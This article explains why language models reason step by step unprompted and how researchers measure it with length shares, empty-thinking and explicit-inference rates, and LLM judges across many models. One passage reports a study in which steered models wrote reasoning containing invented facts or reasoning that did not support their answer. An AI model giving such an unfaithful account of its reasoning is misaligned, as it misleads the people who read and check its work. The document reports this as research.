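# Why some AI models reason step by step without being asked and others answer directly

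## What it means for a model to reason without being asked

For many questions, a language model can write either the answer alone or a series of intermediate steps that ends in the answer. Which it writes depends partly on the user's request and partly on the model. Some models, including multimodal ones that take images as well as text, work through problems in writing without being asked, and some do so even when told to give only the answer. This behaviour is called unprompted or spontaneous reasoning.

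Two models receive the same message, containing only the sum 42 + 79. One replies "121". The other replies that 2 and 9 make 11, that 40 and 70 make 110, and that the total is therefore 121. Anyone who marks only the final answers sees no difference between them. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to show how much replies with the same final answer can vary. Its six examples are one bare number, two replies that contain real inference, two padded with generic or off-topic text, and one that adds a relevant remark without inferring anything. Extra words alone are therefore a poor sign of reasoning, and a very short reply can still contain a genuine step.

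### What the model receives and what it writes

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or fragments of numbers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1854, which a model might write as the token "185" followed by "4". A direct answer consists of those two tokens. A chain-of-thought is a longer sequence that reaches the answer through other tokens, such as "1856 minus 2 equals 1854".

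The network performs a round of computation for every token it produces, and it takes its own earlier tokens as input. A model that writes steps first has therefore done more computation by the time it reaches the answer, and it can use the intermediate results it has written. A direct answer also requires computation, but all of it happens inside the network, where the reader cannot see it. Lei and colleagues judge a reply only by its visible text. When people say that a model "answered without reasoning", they can usually mean only that its reply shows no steps.

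The prompt is the text that the model receives before it begins to write. In a chat product, it contains the user's messages and any earlier replies, and the developer can add a system prompt at the front with standing directions on how the model should behave. Software joins these into a single sequence of tokens using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who use open models, stresses that underneath the chat format every such model just continues a sequence of tokens. The template for many models ends with a marker that opens the model's turn, and without that marker the model may continue the user's message.

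A developer or evaluator can also add text after the marker, so that the model continues a reply it did not begin. This text is called a prefill.

Strictly, a model reasons without being asked only if no part of its prompt requests reasoning. A user who types only "42 + 79" has not asked for steps, but a system prompt the user cannot see may request them. Someone who sees only the chat window therefore cannot always tell whether the reasoning was unprompted.

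### From worked examples to a default

In 2022 researchers treated written reasoning as something they had to draw out of a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this with examples. For most of their mathematics benchmarks, they put eight questions before the real one, each with its solution worked out in words. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only a number as its answer, the model answered 27, which is wrong. When the example included worked steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right. The model was still reasoning on request, because the worked example showed it what to do.

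On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models, while small models gained nothing or got worse. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps caused the improvement. They had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering, and in another test had them give the answer before the reasoning. Both variants scored about the same as answering directly. At least for the models they tested, then, the steps had to have meaningful content and come before the answer to improve accuracy.

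In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompt. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let the model continue, and then fed its text back with a second cue to get the final answer. This method is zero-shot chain-of-thought, where "zero-shot" means without worked examples. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step arithmetic problems. The lower figures come from prompts that ended in a cue such as "The answer is", which prompted the model to give a number immediately, so they don't show what the model would have written if given only the question.

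By 2024 the default had changed. Sprague and colleagues wrote that year that systems like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 "default to CoT when given reasoning problems", and attributed this to post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They offered the remark as background and did not measure how often models do this. It is also a broad generalisation. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models for bare answers to GSM8K questions, and the share of long replies ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

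### Three ways to respond when nobody asks for reasoning

When a user asks a question without requesting reasoning, a deployed system may still write out its steps in the reply. It may instead use a reasoning mode, a built-in setting in which the model produces a separate reasoning trace before the answer, or it may answer directly.

Lei and colleagues drew all three kinds of response from one model, Qwen3-32B, with one geometry problem, which asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With the reasoning mode on, the model worked out the width, the length and the area of 50 inside its trace, and then gave the answer. With the mode off, it set up the same equation in its ordinary reply and solved it there. It still did so when the prompt included the sentence "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The model gave 50 with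 no working only when the experimenters wrote the opening of the answer for it.

The example also shows why "reasoning off" is ambiguous. It may describe the setting or the reply, and here the two did not match.

### The empty think block

A hybrid model can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a well-documented example, and its switch is a small piece of text.

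The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage in which the developers mixed two kinds of example. In the thinking examples, the reply opened with reasoning enclosed between two markers, followed by the answer. In the non-thinking examples, the reply opened with the same markers, with nothing between them. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt specified which kind of reply to give. The developers left the flag out of some thinking examples so that the model would think by default.

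A developer can turn reasoning off by setting the parameter `enable_thinking=False`. The chat template then starts the model's reply with an empty think block, which is the marker that opens the reasoning followed directly by the marker that closes it. The model continues from text in which the thinking has already ended. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions, compares a prompt asking for a poem about the ocean with reasoning on and off. The two versions differ only in the empty block and the white space after it. The user's words are the same and start at the same position in the sequence, which the researchers confirmed for all 541 prompts in their benchmark.

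The off switch is therefore a prefill. It works to the extent that training has taught the model to answer directly after an empty block. The template does not stop the model from writing the same steps after the block, as Qwen3-32B did with the rectangle.

Users can also choose a halfway setting that limits the length of the reasoning trace. When the trace reaches the limit, the software can cut it off and insert a statement that time is limited and the model must answer now. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. Qwen3's developers say they never trained this ability explicitly, and that it emerged once the model had learned both modes.

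### Requested answers and forced answers

An evaluator can try to get a direct answer by asking the model for one or by writing the first words of the answer for the model to continue. Ariel and colleagues used both methods on the same questions and compared the results.

A requested answer is a reply to a prompt that asks for only the final answer but doesn't prevent the model from writing more. For the opening sum, the prompt would contain "42 + 79", the instruction "Give only the final answer, without any working", and a request to put the answer in a box, a formatting command that makes it easy to find. The reply is a requested answer whether the model writes only 121 in a box or first writes out the addition of the units and the tens.

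To force an answer, the evaluator keeps the message the same but writes the opening of the box into the model's reply and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens. With 42 + 79, the reply already starts inside the box, so the obvious continuation is "121" and a closing brace. The model has no room to add the units and tens in sentences first.

A model that answers directly can get even an easy sum wrong, though it will probably be right whether or not it reasons first. Ariel and colleagues give an example from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a boy named Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what to multiply by instead. The answer is 3/2. One Qwen3 model, told to give only the final answer, first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 in 84 tokens. Given the same user message, but with the answer box already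 opened at the start of its reply, it used 12 tokens and wrongly wrote "10 × 3/2", the whole calculation instead of the multiplier. When prompted to think step by step, it answered correctly in 218 tokens.

The length limit matters as much as the prefill. Lei and colleagues also began replies with an open answer box, but they let the models keep writing. Some models then reasoned inside the box, while others closed it and then explained their answer or gave a revised one. Models with a reasoning mode can also put steps in a separate reasoning block, but according to Hugging Face's guide, prefilling the answer closes that block before the model starts to write. A prefill with a tight length limit therefore prevents both the reasoning trace and nearly all working in the reply itself.

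### Why the difference matters

Writing out steps can affect a model's accuracy as well as its style and cost. Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K roughly quadrupled when the same model wrote steps first. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, their model's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sprague and colleagues found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic.

Suppose two equally able models each solve 20% of a set of mathematics problems without written steps and 80% with them. An evaluator tells both to give only the final answer. One model always complies and scores 20%. The other writes out its working on a random half of the questions and scores 50%, assuming those steps help as much as requested ones do. A results table would show the second model 30 points ahead, entirely because it wrote out its working on some questions.

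The same thing happens to the chain-of-thought gain, which is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with a direct answer. Both of these models gain 60 points over forced answers. The first also gains 60 over requested answers, but the second gains only 30, because half of its requested direct answers already contained reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues argue that neither asking for a direct answer nor forcing one is right for every purpose, and this seems correct. A company that will ask its model for bare answers needs to know how the model performs when asked that way, including any reasoning it adds. Someone who wants to know what the model can do without written steps has to force the answer, and accept that starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb some models in ways unrelated to reasoning. The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and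 reject requests to turn reasoning off, so an evaluator can get a direct answer from them only by asking for one or by starting the reply.

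## How unprompted reasoning is detected and counted

To count how often a model reasons unprompted, an evaluator must decide whether each reply contains reasoning. Researchers have often skipped this step and relied on more easily observed signs that a model did not reason: its reasoning mode was off, its reply had no think block, or its reply was short. Lei and colleagues collected real replies that are counterexamples to each sign.

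### Three signs that fail

With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B still wrote 84 words before its answer to an algebra problem from MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn. It rewrote 4 as 2², turned the equation into 2⁸ = 2²ˣ, and solved it to get x = 4.

A missing think block doesn't reliably show that a model answered without reasoning, either. Qwen3-235B, a larger model of the same family, was asked a yes-or-no question about whether a crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress. Its reply had no think block, but it compared the crab's leg span with the mattress's size and drew a conclusion from the comparison.

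Short replies can contain reasoning too. On a GSM8K word problem, Qwen3-235B wrote "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" inside its answer box and nothing after it, which is the whole calculation. For this problem and the crab question, the experimenters had opened the answer box for the model. Long replies can also contain little relevant reasoning. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote 137 words before answering whether the biblical Eve was in an incestuous relationship. Most of those words were an argument that the survival of humanity has great moral value, which hardly bears on the question.

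### Counting long replies

Ariel and colleagues still use length, but only to set an upper bound. They ask a model for its final answer alone, count the tokens in each reply, and call a reply long if it runs past 16 tokens. The long-answer share is then

w = (requested answers longer than 16 tokens) ÷ (all requested answers)

A short script can compute w without an answer key or a second model to read the replies. A small sample is enough, at least in mathematics, where w from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with w from the full run.

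The cutoff of 16 matches the limit that Ariel and colleagues set on forced answers. With a cutoff of 8, some "long" replies would still fit within that limit, and with a cutoff of 32 or 64, some "short" replies would have room for working that a forced answer does not allow. The choice of cutoff greatly affects the result, as the averages over their panel of open models show. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of logic and language tasks.

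| Cutoff in tokens | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73% | 68% | 58% |
| 16 | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| 32 | 30% | 33% | 19% |
| 64 | 21% | 26% | 10% |

To find out what the long replies contained, Ariel and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 5, read 2,525 of the requested answers. They drew the sample at random within each benchmark, model and band of length. The judge saw the prompt and the reply, but not the correct answer, the name of the model or any score. It gave each reply one of three labels:

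- **Reasoning:** at least one step toward the answer that the question does not already state, such as a calculation or a deduction. A mistaken step counts too, and so does one that comes after the answer.
- **Extra text:** wording around the answer that takes no step toward it, for example a preamble or a restatement of the question.
- **Answer only:** the answer and nothing else.

At most 1% of short replies on any benchmark contained reasoning. Among long replies, the share was 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, 63% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, and most of the other long replies only added text. So w counts nearly every reply that contains reasoning, along with many that do not. Multiplying w by these shares suggests that roughly 27% of requested answers on GSM8K contained reasoning, compared with a w of 43%, and roughly 14% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with a w of 32%.

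The excess also differs between models. The judge found reasoning in all 80 long mathematics replies it read from Qwen4-Max, a commercial model running with its reasoning mode off. For that model w is close to the true rate, but for a model that often restates the question it may be far too high. Across models, w and the judged share of reasoning replies correlated at 0.84 on GSM8K, 0.87 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on BIG-Bench Hard. So w can separate models that often reason from models that rarely do, but it is not precise enough to rank models with similar rates.

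The method worked poorly on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of the answers are long names, which can take a reply past 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of the long replies contained a step, and the correlation between w and the judged share fell to 0.41. Raising the cutoff did not solve the problem. Of the replies longer than 64 tokens, 60% contained reasoning, but these were only 13% of all the replies that did, because most of the reasoning on HotpotQA was brief. Length is a useful sign of reasoning when the answer is a number or a letter, but evaluators should be wary of w when the answer is a phrase.

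### Splitting the reply into working and answer

Lei and colleagues split a model's response to a question Q into a pair (T, A), where A is the last final answer their software can read and T is all the visible text before it. T includes any think block, as well as any working or lead-in in the ordinary reply. They then take three measurements.

The Empty-Thinking Rate (ETR) is the share of replies that give an answer and nothing more:

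ETR = 100% × (replies with a readable answer and no other substantive text) ÷ (all replies)

The reply may put the answer in a box or similar wrapper. The check covers the whole reply, so an explanation after the answer also disqualifies the reply. An answer in a format the software cannot read disqualifies it too.

The second measurement, question relevance, estimates how closely T bears on the question. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. Lei and colleagues convert Q and T with one such model, which they instruct to look for text containing reasoning relevant to the question, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

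QRel(Q, T) = cos(φ(Q), φ(T)), or 0 if T is empty

Here φ stands for the embedding model, and the reported figure is the average over all replies. Longer replies do not always score higher. On a multiple-choice question about American military spending as a share of GDP, a 23-word reply that recalled the figure and named the option scored 0.896, while a 144-word reply that calculated the share and ruled out the other options scored 0.831. Low scores are hard to interpret. The empty phrase "The correct answer is:" scored 0.310 on the same question, more than the 0.276 for the 137 words about Eve. A reply can also be relevant without containing any inference, and Lei and colleagues do not treat this score as proof of reasoning.

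For that they use the Explicit Inference Rate (EIR). A judge, GPT-5.5, receives only Q and T and chooses one of five labels: generic or off-topic, paraphrase, relevant but without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. It must also copy out the passage that supports its choice. Only explicit reasoning counts:

EIR = 100% × (replies whose T the judge labels explicit reasoning) ÷ (all replies)

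One concrete step is enough to count as reasoning, even if it is shallow or mistaken. A reply with an empty T scores zero without going to the judge. ETR and EIR may not add up to 100%, because a reply that only paraphrases the question or opens with a pleasantry counts toward neither.

### Five replies to one sum

The table applies the written rules of both schemes to five invented replies to "42 + 79 = ?". Square brackets stand for the answer box. The second and third columns follow Ariel and colleagues' rules, and the last two follow Lei and colleagues'.

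| Reply | Past 16 tokens? | Three-label judge | Answer only (ETR)? | Explicit inference (EIR)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [121] | No | Answer only | Yes | No |
| 80 + 41 = [121] | No | Reasoning | No | Yes |
| Happy to help! Here is the answer to the addition problem that you have just asked me: [121] | Yes | Extra text | No | No |
| 2 and 9 make 11, and 40 and 70 make 110, so the total is [121] | Yes | Reasoning | No | Yes |
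| [121] I got this by adding 2 and 9 to make 11, and then 40 and 70 to make 110. | Yes | Reasoning | No | No |

The reply "80 + 41 = [121]" moves 1 from one number to the other. This is a reasoning step, but it fits within 16 tokens, so it counts as a direct answer under w. The sample that Ariel and colleagues had judged contained almost no replies like this. The cheerful preamble raises w even though it doesn't help work out the sum.

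The two judges differ only on replies that give the answer before the explanation. Ariel and colleagues' rubric accepts a step anywhere in the reply. Lei and colleagues judge only the text T, which ends where the answer begins, so T is empty in these replies.

### Explanations that come after the answer

A model can use only the tokens already in the sequence. The last reply starts with 121, and the sentence about adding 2 and 9 comes later, so that sentence cannot have helped produce the answer. The network may have done a similar addition internally, but it would have done so whether or not an explanation followed.

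Experiments support this, including Wei and colleagues' test, which placed the reasoning after the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a study of prompts for a single puzzle, found that a structured reasoning prompt stopped working when the model had to state its conclusion first.

Whether a model explains itself before or after answering matters for opinions as well as arithmetic. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put survey questions about affordable housing to three models in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. The figures below are the shares of choices that matched the model's choices when it gave no explanation.

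| Model | Choice first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Qwen and Gemma made almost the same choices with an explanation as without one, as long as they chose before explaining. Phi-4 changed about a fifth of its choices even when it chose first. The explanation cannot have caused these changes, because Phi-4 had not written it yet, but the request for one was already in the prompt and seems to have shifted some choices.

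Evaluators should count only the text before the answer, as EIR does, if they want to know whether written steps could have improved it. They should also count the text after the answer if they want to know whether a model obeys a request for a bare answer, or how many tokens it uses.

It is unclear how often the distinction matters in practice. Lei and colleagues found only 62 replies out of 445,180 that began with the boxed answer and then continued. Ariel and colleagues recounted w using only the tokens up to the end of the first complete answer box, and it fell by 4.2 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on BIG-Bench Hard and 1.8 on MATH-500. This means that roughly 2% to 4% of replies in their panel completed a first answer within 16 tokens and kept going. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Ariel and colleagues' test allows a short lead-in before the box and their panel includes many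 older models.

When a model corrects itself, the same text can come after one answer and before another. In the crab example, Qwen3-235B first completed the box with "yes", then compared the sizes, and then corrected itself to "no", so the comparison could have helped only with the second answer. Lei and colleagues have a separate rule for replies that they begin themselves. They mark the first boxed answer for accuracy and treat all the text outside that opening statement as T. Of 22,748 such replies, 6.3% contained a later box that differed from the first. This rule also misses some reasoning, because it removes the first box together with its contents. A reply with the calculation "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160" in that box therefore looks like a direct answer.

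The reasoning a model writes before an answer does not necessarily produce that answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a linear probe, which measures a network's internal activity along one direction, could predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activity along that direction made the model change its answer, and the model then sometimes wrote reasoning that contained invented facts or did not support the conclusion. A high EIR therefore shows that a model wrote inferential steps where they could have helped, but not that they did help.

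### How well the judges agree with people

Both research groups checked their judges against human readers. Two raters labelled 150 of the replies in Ariel and colleagues' sample without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. The judge agreed with one rater on 84% of replies and with the other on 85%, while the raters agreed with each other on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 and 0.72 between the judge and the raters, and 0.67 between the raters. Most disagreements were about whether a reply contained reasoning or only extra text. The judge is about as reliable as a person, but people do not fully agree on what counts as a step.

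Lei and colleagues report much closer agreement. They sampled 600 replies, and five annotators read the 402 that had text before the answer. The annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 an average of 98.8% of the time on whether a reply contained explicit inference. That figure automatically counts the 198 replies with no text before the answer as agreement, and without them it is about 98.2%. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.948 among the annotators for the same yes-or-no decision.

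The difference between the studies is probably due partly to the replies they used. Ariel and colleagues drew replies from each length band and asked for three labels, which brings in many fragments that are hard to classify. Lei and colleagues' sample included easy cases, since all five annotators found inference in every open-ended reply written with the reasoning mode off but with no instruction against reasoning.

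The annotators' relevance ratings also correlated well with the embedding scores (average rank correlation 0.829). For ETR, manually checking whether any text came before the answer gave the same result as the automatic method on 565 of the 600 replies. The other 35 differed because ETR also requires an answer in a readable format, so a low ETR can partly reflect poor formatting.

Changing the judge affects the results more for some tasks than others. Lei and colleagues had both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same replies, and the two agreed about explicit inference on 97.3% of them. But for multiple-choice questions with the reasoning mode off, the EIR was 45.6% with GPT-5.5 as judge and 40.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. Differences of a few points between models on such questions are too small to support strong conclusions, at least when different judges produced the figures.

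### Counting "wait" and "hmm"

A method that takes less work is to count words that often accompany written reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in replies from hybrid models. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B produced 83,703 of them with its reasoning mode on and 646 with it off. The paper interprets the 646 as a sign that reasoning leaks into the ordinary reply.

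These words are signs of hesitation and second thoughts, and a model can reason without either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the study's example of a model that does not think, wrote an average of 703 tokens per MATH-500 problem and not one marker word. Replies that long to competition problems very likely contained working. On AIME24, a set of harder competition problems, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off produced only 24 marker words in total, yet the study's judge found reasoning in 98% of the replies it read. This reasoning may well have been prompted, since the study's example prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step.

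Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, allow for length by dividing the number of marker words by the number of tokens in the reply:

marker density = (reasoning markers) ÷ (generated tokens)

They tracked marker density in three hybrid models that they trained further with the reasoning mode off. Density rose with accuracy across the trained versions, with a correlation of 0.85. But two models can improve by similar amounts and still differ widely in how often they write words like "wait". When the researchers skipped the further training and instead shifted a model's internal activity toward its thinking state, its accuracy rose about as much as the best trained version's. Its marker density reached 89–97% of the level in thinking mode, while the trained versions reached only 58–69%.

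## How often language models reason unprompted

How often a model reasons without being asked depends on the prompt as well as the model. The same model may give a single number when asked for only the answer, but a page of working when given just the question. The studies below used prompts ranging from a bare question to an explicit instruction not to reason, so comparing figures within a study is safer than comparing them between studies.

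### Asked for the answer alone

Ariel and colleagues provide the broadest set of rates of unprompted reasoning. Their main panel contains 29 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. The models have up to 35 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size.

| Family (developer) | Models in the panel |
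|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2B, 7B; Gemma 2 9B, 27B; Gemma 3 4B, 12B, 27B; Gemma 4 31B |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 2 7B, 13B; Llama 3 8B; Llama 3.1 8B |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | Mistral 7B (two versions); Mistral NeMo; Mistral Small 3.1 24B |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Phi-3 mini, medium; Phi-4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5 7B; Qwen3 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B (two versions); Qwen3.5 9B, 35B-A3B; Qwen3.6 27B, 35B-A3B |

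In a name like 35B-A3B, the first number is the model's total parameters in billions, and the second is how many billion it uses for each token. The researchers later added six more open models, four of them with at least 70 billion parameters, and one commercial model, Qwen4-Max.

Every model that had a reasoning mode ran with it turned off. Each model answered the same questions under 24 prompt templates, drawn at random (with some repeats) from a set that varied in wording, separators and layout. For the requested answers, the prompt asked for only the final answer, in a box. The questions were the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, 1,350 questions from BIG-Bench Hard and 1,000 from HotpotQA. Qwen4-Max answered only 100 questions from each benchmark.

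The long-answer share w averaged 43% across the panel on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The medians were lower, at 31% for GSM8K, 29% for MATH-500 and 21% for BIG-Bench Hard, because a few models wrote at length almost every time. On GSM8K, the models covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The differences between models are stable. When the researchers reran five of the models on MATH-500 with some randomness in the choice of each token, their combined w did not change.

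The true rates of reasoning are lower, because w also counts wordy replies. Based on the judge's labels, they are about 29% on MATH-500 and only 7% on HotpotQA. HotpotQA supplies the passages that contain the facts, and many models seem to have just named the answer.

How often these models write out their reasoning depends heavily on the prompt. When Ariel and colleagues left out the instruction about working, the average w on GSM8K rose to 100%, so nearly all these models write at length by default on grade-school mathematics. They differ in how readily they stop doing so when the prompt asks for the answer alone.

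### Rates for individual models

The table shows w for the additional models, their smaller relatives in the panel, and one other panel model. Each model was asked to give only the answer.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | – | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 41.4% | 7.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 27.4% | 10.8% | 2.9% |
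| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 | 9.7% | 38.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 4.3% | 12.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 125 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35 | 1% | 4% | – |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9 | 0.5% | 31.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.9 | 2.4% | 34.1% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 0.3% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Panel median | | 31.0% | 28.6% | 21.3% |

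Many of these models write at length more often on some kinds of tasks than on others. Ministral 3 8B almost never wrote at length on grade-school problems but did so on nearly a third of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote at length more often on the easier mathematics, and Qwen3.5 9B did so mostly on logic and language tasks. The ranking of these three models therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

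The family name is a poor guide too. Qwen models account for both the highest rate in the table and the lowest on GSM8K.

Llama 3.1 70B's long replies, like Qwen4-Max's, seem to have contained real reasoning. On the GSM8K questions it answered at length, Llama scored about 59 points higher than when the researchers forced it to answer the same questions directly, and padding could hardly have produced that improvement.

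At the other extreme, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B was asked for only a boxed answer, but in 81% of its replies to GSM8K questions it gave the answer without the box. These replies were typically three tokens long.

### Size and accuracy

Larger models do not consistently reason more or less often than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B wrote at length more often than Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, but less often on MATH-500. In the Qwen3.5 series, the smallest model wrote at length most often on all three benchmarks. In the Mistral 3 series, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote at length more often than the 8.9-billion and 675-billion models on GSM8K and MATH-500.

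This evidence is thin because each series has only one model per size. Larger versions can also differ from smaller ones in architecture and in the numerical precision at which the researchers ran them. The results show that bigger models don't always reason more, but size could still have a weaker effect.

Accuracy is no better a guide. When told to reason step by step, Qwen4-Max and the six additional open models all solved between 94% and 97% of the GSM8K problems. Yet when asked for the answer alone, they wrote at length on anywhere from 0.3% to 76% of them. On MATH-500, the two Qwen models are both very accurate with chain-of-thought, but their rates are far apart:

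| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500 with chain-of-thought | w on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | 99% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 97% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 93% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90% | 11.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 34.1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 82% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 7.9% |

On average, stronger models may still have a weak tendency to reason more. Across the panel, the accuracy advantage of requested answers over forced ones grew with a model's score on an independent capability index, as it would if stronger models added more reasoning. But on the two mathematics benchmarks the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and on BIG-Bench Hard missing answer boxes may explain part of the trend. Even if the tendency is real, it is far too weak to predict what a particular model will do.

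These comparisons cannot explain why two models differ. Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.5 122B-A10B come from the same company but are different products with different training, and their replies alone cannot show which difference matters.

### Reasoning mode off, with no instruction about working

Lei and colleagues tested six models whose reasoning can be turned off or nearly off: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. They set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" and used Gemini's "minimal" setting, which they treat as nearly off. In the basic prompt, they asked for the final answer in a box and neither requested nor forbade step-by-step working.

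The questions were of three types, with two benchmarks for each. BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-or-no questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, and GSM8K and MATH require the model to produce its own answer. The two smaller Qwen models answered every question. The other models answered all 687 StrategyQA questions and 1,000 from each of the other benchmarks.

On the open-ended mathematics, the models whose rates the study lists individually had nearly the same Explicit Inference Rate, between 99.6% and 99.9% for the three Qwen models and 99.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This fits the 100% long-answer share that Ariel and colleagues found on GSM8K when their prompt did not mention working. But the rate depends heavily on the prompt. When asked for the answer alone, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a later version, wrote at length on only 10% of GSM8K problems.

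The Qwen models differed more on the other types of question:

| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.3% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 37.1% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.2% | 68.7% | 99.7% |

The figures are Explicit Inference Rates with the reasoning mode off. The middle-sized model reasoned least on every type of question, though the difference is negligible on open-ended questions. Here too, the rate does not rise steadily with size.

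Models differ most clearly on MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects. Each cell below gives the Empty-Thinking Rate (how often a model gives only an answer), followed by the Explicit Inference Rate, which comes from a smaller sample for the two largest models.

| Subject area | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 36.8% / 56.6% | 95.5% / 4.1% | 40.6% / 49.8% | 1.7% / 82.7% |
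| Social sciences | 78.2% / 16.2% | 87.7% / 10.7% | 41.4% / 49.6% | 2.2% / 69.2% |
| Science and mathematics | 34.3% / 60.2% | 36.4% / 59.7% | 6.2% / 85.5% | 0.3% / 83.5% |
| Other | 68.1% / 17.8% | 89.5% / 9.6% | 29.3% / 49.8% | 3.1% / 55.1% |

When given the same humanities questions and the same request for a boxed answer, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer 95.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7% of the time. But in the "other" subjects, which include medicine and business, roughly four in ten of DeepSeek's replies contained extra text with no inference. Counting answer-only replies would therefore overstate how much more DeepSeek reasons than the Qwen models.

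Two subjects account for much of the humanities gap between the two smaller Qwen models in how often they gave only the answer. On 895 questions about moral scenarios, Qwen3-4B never did so and Qwen3-32B always did. On 1,534 questions about professional law, Qwen3-4B gave only the answer 11.5% of the time and Qwen3-32B 98.6%. These subjects make up about half of the humanities questions, and without them the gap shrinks from 59 percentage points to about 23. In abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, neither model ever gave only the answer.

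A model's average rate can depend heavily on the mix of subjects in the test. The two models behaved similarly on most subjects that require calculation, but very differently on some subjects where a model can choose an option from recall or judgement. All four models were most accurate in science and mathematics, where they were also least likely to give only the answer, so accuracy does not explain the pattern either.

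### Told not to reason

In another condition, Lei and colleagues told the models to give the final answer without any reasoning. The table shows how often each model gave only the answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| StrategyQA | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
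| MMLU | 97.1% | 99.5% | 90.4% | 97.3% | 100% | 0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 99.0% | 54.2% | 72.4% | 100% | 0% |
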